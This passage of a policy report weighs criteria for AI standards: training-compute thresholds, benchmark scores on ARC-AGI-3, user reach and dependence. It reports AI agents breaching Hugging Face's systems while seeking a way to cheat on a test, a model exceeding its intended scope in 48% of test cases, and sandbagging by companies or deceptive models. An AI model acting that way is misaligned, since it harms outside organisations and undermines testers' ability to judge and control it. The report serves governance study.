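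A narrower version of the criterion that covered only frontier models would have excluded CrowdStrike, AWS and Cloudflare. It would have included the models in the September outages, but it would have tested only their capabilities, which would not have caught a routing error. It would have applied to the incidents at Hugging Face and Irregular if it covered models before release. A rule tied to release, like Hassabis's, would have missed the internal model that drove the Hugging Face breach.

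### Which failures were systemic

CrowdStrike's update was a systemic failure because one mistake seriously disrupted hospitals, airlines and other organisations at once. The AWS outage probably qualifies too, though most customers lost hours of service rather than days. Cloudflare's outage is borderline because it affected a huge number of people, but most of its traffic returned the same afternoon. All three failures spread because many organisations depended on the same provider, and none required a capable AI model.

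The AI-service outages in July and September inconvenienced many people and stopped some from working, but the companies and news outlets that described them reported no serious harm to society. Outages of the same length and frequency could become systemic if hospitals and banks began using these models for urgent work.

The agent incidents were warnings of direct harm, and OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". The agents harmed an outside company, and Irregular's tests affected several more, but the harm was limited to a fairly small number of organisations. That doesn't show that direct harm is the smaller risk, because companies have built up their dependence on shared software over decades, while models that can break into several companies' systems on their own are very new.

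The Hugging Face breach also came close to combining both routes. The agents needed no customers to get in, but they reached the systems of a platform that thousands of developers rely on. They were looking for a way to cheat on a test, but an attacker with the same access and a different aim might have gone after the public models.

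## Whether each criterion can be applied before the harm

To cover the systems in those seven cases in advance, a committee would have needed facts about them. In several cases, one company held those facts and had no duty to share them. For instance, nobody outside OpenAI could have assessed the internal model that broke into Hugging Face. Standards bodies and lawmakers therefore use proxies instead. There are four for AI, and they differ in how early a figure is available and who has it.

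| Proxy | When a figure first exists | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | The developer, and any cloud company that rents it the chips |
| Benchmark scores | Once there is a model to test | Before release, the developer and the testers it invites |
| Reach (number of users) | On release, or slightly earlier if the model replaces another in an existing product | The developer and the companies that resell access |
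| Dependence | Once customers build the model into their work | Customers and their suppliers, and supervisors where the law requires registers |

The systemic-impact criterion relies mostly on the first three proxies and the shared-infrastructure criterion on the last. The interoperability criterion needs none of them, because a committee can ask who is waiting for a specification.

### The case for training compute

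Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute only as an initial filter. A model above the threshold gets closer scrutiny, and tests of what it can do then determine which safeguards it needs.

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it can be applied before training. Large training runs cost millions of dollars, so developers plan them in advance and can estimate the compute before they start. Outsiders can also check the figure. At full speed, one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations a week, according to Heim and Koessler. A developer that wanted to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 13 weeks would need about 4,000 of these chips running at full speed, and more in practice. A cloud company would almost certainly notice an order of that size, and it could confirm the total without seeing the model's design or training data.

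Training costs also rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million, using an optimistic rental price for chips, so most small developers fall below the threshold. They also consider the threshold hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute without improving its methods usually gets a weaker model.

Measuring compute may even help identify models with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that more capable models will probably have unexpected dangerous abilities, and a benchmark can find only the abilities its questions cover.

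The weakness of compute as a criterion is that it is linked to harm only indirectly. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater ability, and greater ability tends to mean greater risk. If each of these three correlations were 0.8, and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, about 0.51. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy".

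### Hooker's objections

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) thinks compute thresholds in their current form will probably fail. She points out that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

Her main evidence is the progress of small models. On a public leaderboard, the best models with 13 billion parameters or fewer improved from an average score of about 39% to 77% in two years. One model with 8 billion parameters easily beat another with 176 billion. Some of the improvement may come from test questions that leaked into training data, but probably not all of it. Compute also doesn't reflect safety work. If two developers use the same amount and only one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, a rule based on compute treats both models the same.

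Hooker's best example, from biology, shows how a compute threshold could cover a harmless model and miss a dangerous one. A US executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. One protein model exceeded it sixfold but did not clearly pose more risk than earlier models. If less than half of a model's training data was biological, the general threshold applied instead. That threshold was a thousand times higher, so a model with dangerous biological abilities could stay below it.

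Both papers treat compute as a crude measure, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Heim and Koessler reasonably accept some mistakes above the threshold, because a harmless model there merely undergoes tests it didn't need. But a dangerous model below the threshold never gets the better tests, so the threshold's usefulness depends on how many such models there are. Evidence since 2024 suggests there could be more of them than Heim and Koessler expected.

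### Run-time compute, distillation and GPT-5

After training, a model can use more computation on each question by reasoning for longer or producing many answers and choosing the best. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations could then perform like one trained with 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵.

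Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed compute thresholds in the EU, the US and the UK and found that all of them ignore compute used at run time. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that running models took about four times as much compute as training them. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that computes more at run time, though these figures are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

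A committee can't just add run-time compute to the threshold, because users decide how much to use after the model's release. It could ask providers to monitor run-time compute. Ansari examined 20 methods of monitoring, verifying or controlling models at run time, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. But they depend on a cooperative provider, and he rated none of them adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

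Distillation raises a different question, whether to count the compute that went into the larger model. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train a small model, and another 10²⁴ to have a larger model write the training data. The total is 5 × 10²⁴, half the EU's threshold. If the 2 × 10²⁶ operations that went into the larger model also count, the total is about 20 times the threshold. The small model is equally capable under either count. Fine-tuning takes even less compute, typically less than 1% of that used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

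A better model may not take more compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Epoch AI attributes this to new methods for post-training, the later stages of training. In its illustration, a developer that once spent $200 million on the first stage and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million, respectively. The comparison covers only the final training run, and OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 overall once its experiments are included.

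GPT-4.5's size didn't guarantee ability either. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI analyst says he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

A rule that ranked models by training compute would therefore have put GPT-4.5 ahead of the more capable GPT-5. A fixed threshold could still have caught both, since Epoch AI's estimate doesn't put GPT-5 below either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. But Heim and Koessler thought a margin of about tenfold could allow for improvements after the main training run, and a tenfold reduction in compute would use up that whole margin. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. Training compute may then be a good way to rank the largest models again, but it would still miss distilled ones.

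As training methods improve, a regulator has to lower the threshold to keep covering the same abilities. But more small developers can then afford to cross it, and cheaper chips add to their number. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, as Heim and Koessler report, a $7 million training run costs $3.5 million about two years later.

Hooker prefers a threshold that adjusts automatically to each year's models, combined with an index of several risk measures. But a moving threshold can quickly exclude older models. Heim and Koessler say training compute has grown fourfold a year. If the threshold rises at that rate, a model that starts at five times the threshold falls below it after about 14 months.

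### ARC-AGI-3 and its two set-ups

Benchmarks measure ability directly. In Heim and Koessler's rough ranking of possible metrics, tests of a model's capabilities track risk better than compute does but are easier to circumvent. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, illustrates how hard benchmarks can be to use as thresholds.

The benchmark consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, and a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50% by its revised figures. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra and published two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

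ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two set-ups differ. The Standard set-up gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for Astra, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations. Testers can also set how much reasoning the model does.

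| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Suppose a standards body adopted a benchmark rule like Hassabis's, with a threshold of 50%. Under the Standard set-up, Astra would be in scope at the two highest reasoning settings in the table and out of scope at the other three. With the Provider Adapter, it would be in scope at every setting. The body also couldn't assume that less reasoning means a lower score, because Astra scored lower on "low" than on "none" in the Standard set-up.

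OpenAI had complained about the Standard set-up in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official set-up, and 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed conversations, which OpenAI's own products use. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

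Here OpenAI wanted the higher score, but a developer hoping to avoid review could get a low one without cheating, by accepting the tester's default settings.

The Standard set-up is fairer for comparing developers. But to decide scope, a committee should probably use the highest score the model achieves in any configuration its developer sells or uses, since an attacker will also look for the best configuration. The committee also has to state which configuration it used. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard set-up, where Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes between the two set-ups.

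Scores also improved too quickly for annual reviews to keep up. A committee that reviewed its list of models every March would have found none scoring above 1% in 2026, and Astra would have been in use for about six months before the next review. Once models score close to 100%, the test can't show which is best, so a committee that covers only the most advanced models needs a harder test.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger. ARC Prize notes that its games have closed-ended rules and don't represent the complexity of the real world. A high score is a reason to look more closely at a model, but it doesn't show whether the model can help make a pathogen.

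Tests of dangerous behaviour sometimes come only after the harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new evaluation informed by the breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out. It tests whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in none. The result is useful for judging Astra, but nobody had this test at the time of the attack.

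Cost limits how many models a committee can test. The Astra runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. A standards body could afford that for a few models, but testing 2,000 models at $20,000 each would cost $40 million. A serious test of biological risk also needs specialists.

### Models that hide their ability and models that catch up

Heim and Koessler warn that a company might deliberately make its model underperform on a capability test, or that a deceptive model might do so itself. Researchers call this sandbagging. Testers can counter it to some extent by fine-tuning the model for the task or giving it better tools, but they can never be sure they have found everything the model can do.

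One high score on a capability test should be enough to bring a model into scope, because a model that carries out a cyberattack under fair conditions has that ability, whatever its other scores. A low score is weaker evidence, since the model may have had poor tools or a reason to fail. A committee should therefore require several kinds of evidence before leaving a model out.

Training compute can serve as a cross-check on test scores. If a model trained with 10²⁶ operations scores below one trained with 10²⁴, testers should look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. But the low score may also be genuine, as with GPT-4.5, which took a lot of compute to train and performed below expectations.

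Combining the two proxies also saves testing time. The body with 40 specialists, which could examine 44 models a year, might choose 30 of them by a compute threshold. It could use the other 14 examinations for models that fall below the threshold but worry it for other reasons, such as distillation from a frontier model or training on biological data. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models need, so a general threshold will rarely catch them.

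Open models create a timing problem for committees that set a fixed threshold for dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that new frontier abilities will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year, including in open models that run on a personal computer. A model that meets the threshold could therefore be on millions of laptops within a year.

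The committee can use the delay to prepare defences that don't require control of the model, such as checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA.

### What a committee can learn about reach and dependence

Heim and Koessler expect the number of users to indicate the risk of accidents and, to some extent, misuse. The number doesn't help with harm that comes before release, such as the theft of a model. The EU's Digital Services Act is a precedent for using it, since the act requires systemic risk assessments from online platforms with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A model's users are harder to count than a platform's because they are often spread across many companies' products.

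A model's reach can sometimes be known before release, because a new version often takes over its predecessor's users. If a company plans to switch an app with 60 million users to a new model, it knows the model's initial reach in advance. A deployment standard could require the company to report that figure before the switch. For an entirely new product, the company can only forecast reach.

Dependence can be inherited in the same way, but it is harder to measure. DORA's registers cover only finance, and even a complete customer list doesn't show how long customers would take to switch. A bank that has never tried its backup model may report a two-hour switching time because its contract promises it. A practice switch would give the committee a better figure and might reveal that the backup relies on the same cloud provider as the main model.

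### Four systems on release day

Four invented systems show what each criterion would require a committee to know in advance:

- A laboratory starts using a frontier model for its own research. It trained the model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and 500 of its employees have access. It has no plans to sell it.
- Three software companies replace the model in the programs that 400 banks use to check payments. The new model is of middling ability and took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.
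- A company publishes a protocol that lets one AI agent pass a customer's permission to spend money to another. Four other companies have promised to support it.
- A developer is about to publish the weights of an open model. It took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, with data from a larger model, and matches what the leading models could do eight months ago, including in cyberattacks.

Release day for the first model is the day the laboratory's staff start to use it.

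| System | Interoperability | Shared infrastructure | Systemic impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal frontier model | No: no outside product needs to connect to it | No: nobody outside depends on it | Yes: if the committee knows that it exists and what it can do |
| Banks' model | Only its interface: if banks want to be able to change models | Yes: if the committee knows who uses it, for what, and how long a switch would take | Yes: if the committee has the same facts |
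| Agent protocol | Yes: if at least two companies seem likely to implement it independently | Not yet: nobody relies on it | Doubtful: any serious harm depends on how people use it later |
| Open-weight model | No: a user can run it without a shared specification | Not yet: nobody has built on it | Yes: if the committee tests for a fixed set of dangerous abilities |

The extended interoperability criterion could cover either the internal model or the open one through comparable testing, but only after two evaluators had decided to test that model.

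Compute gives the earliest warning about the internal model, which is at 20 times the EU's threshold. A cloud company could confirm the figure if the laboratory rents its chips, but if the laboratory owns them, a committee may have to rely on its word. A benchmark rule tied to release, like Hassabis's, would never apply because the model is not released. The AI Act may not help much either. A laboratory can argue that it has not placed the model on the market, although Ansari cites research that finds the act does apply to systems used internally, with only narrow exceptions. He adds that nobody has worked out in detail how to apply those duties to a model as it runs. A voluntary standards body can partly make up for not knowing about internal models by writing its standard for any model above a stated amount of compute, including models that are never released. The laboratory would then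 know that the standard was meant for it.

The banks' model looks unimportant by every measure except dependence. Its compute is less than a third of the EU's threshold, its test scores are middling, and it has 400 business users, far fewer than the 10,000 at which the AI Act presumes reach. The banks and the three software companies have the useful evidence. If those companies serve 180, 140 and 80 banks, a committee that asks only the largest will find fewer than half of the banks. A committee that uses the systemic-impact criterion must collect the same evidence, but might never think to if it started with tests of dangerous abilities.

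The agent protocol is the easiest to judge because a committee can learn most of what it needs from the five companies' public statements, even though there is no training compute to measure or model to test. If the companies don't keep their promises, the committee will have wasted some drafting time. Waiting for proof that others depend on the protocol could create more work. If the committee finds a flaw on release day, it has to persuade five companies to fix it, but two years later it might have to persuade 5,000.

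The open-weight model's training compute is 20% below the EU's threshold, and a benchmark threshold that rose with the leading models' scores would exclude it too. A fixed test of cyberattack ability would cover it, but release day is too late to start testing because publication is irreversible. The committee would need a standard in place before then, such as one under which developers test any model trained on a frontier model's outputs before publishing it. The leading models showed the same ability eight months before the release, which gave the committee notice that such a model was likely.
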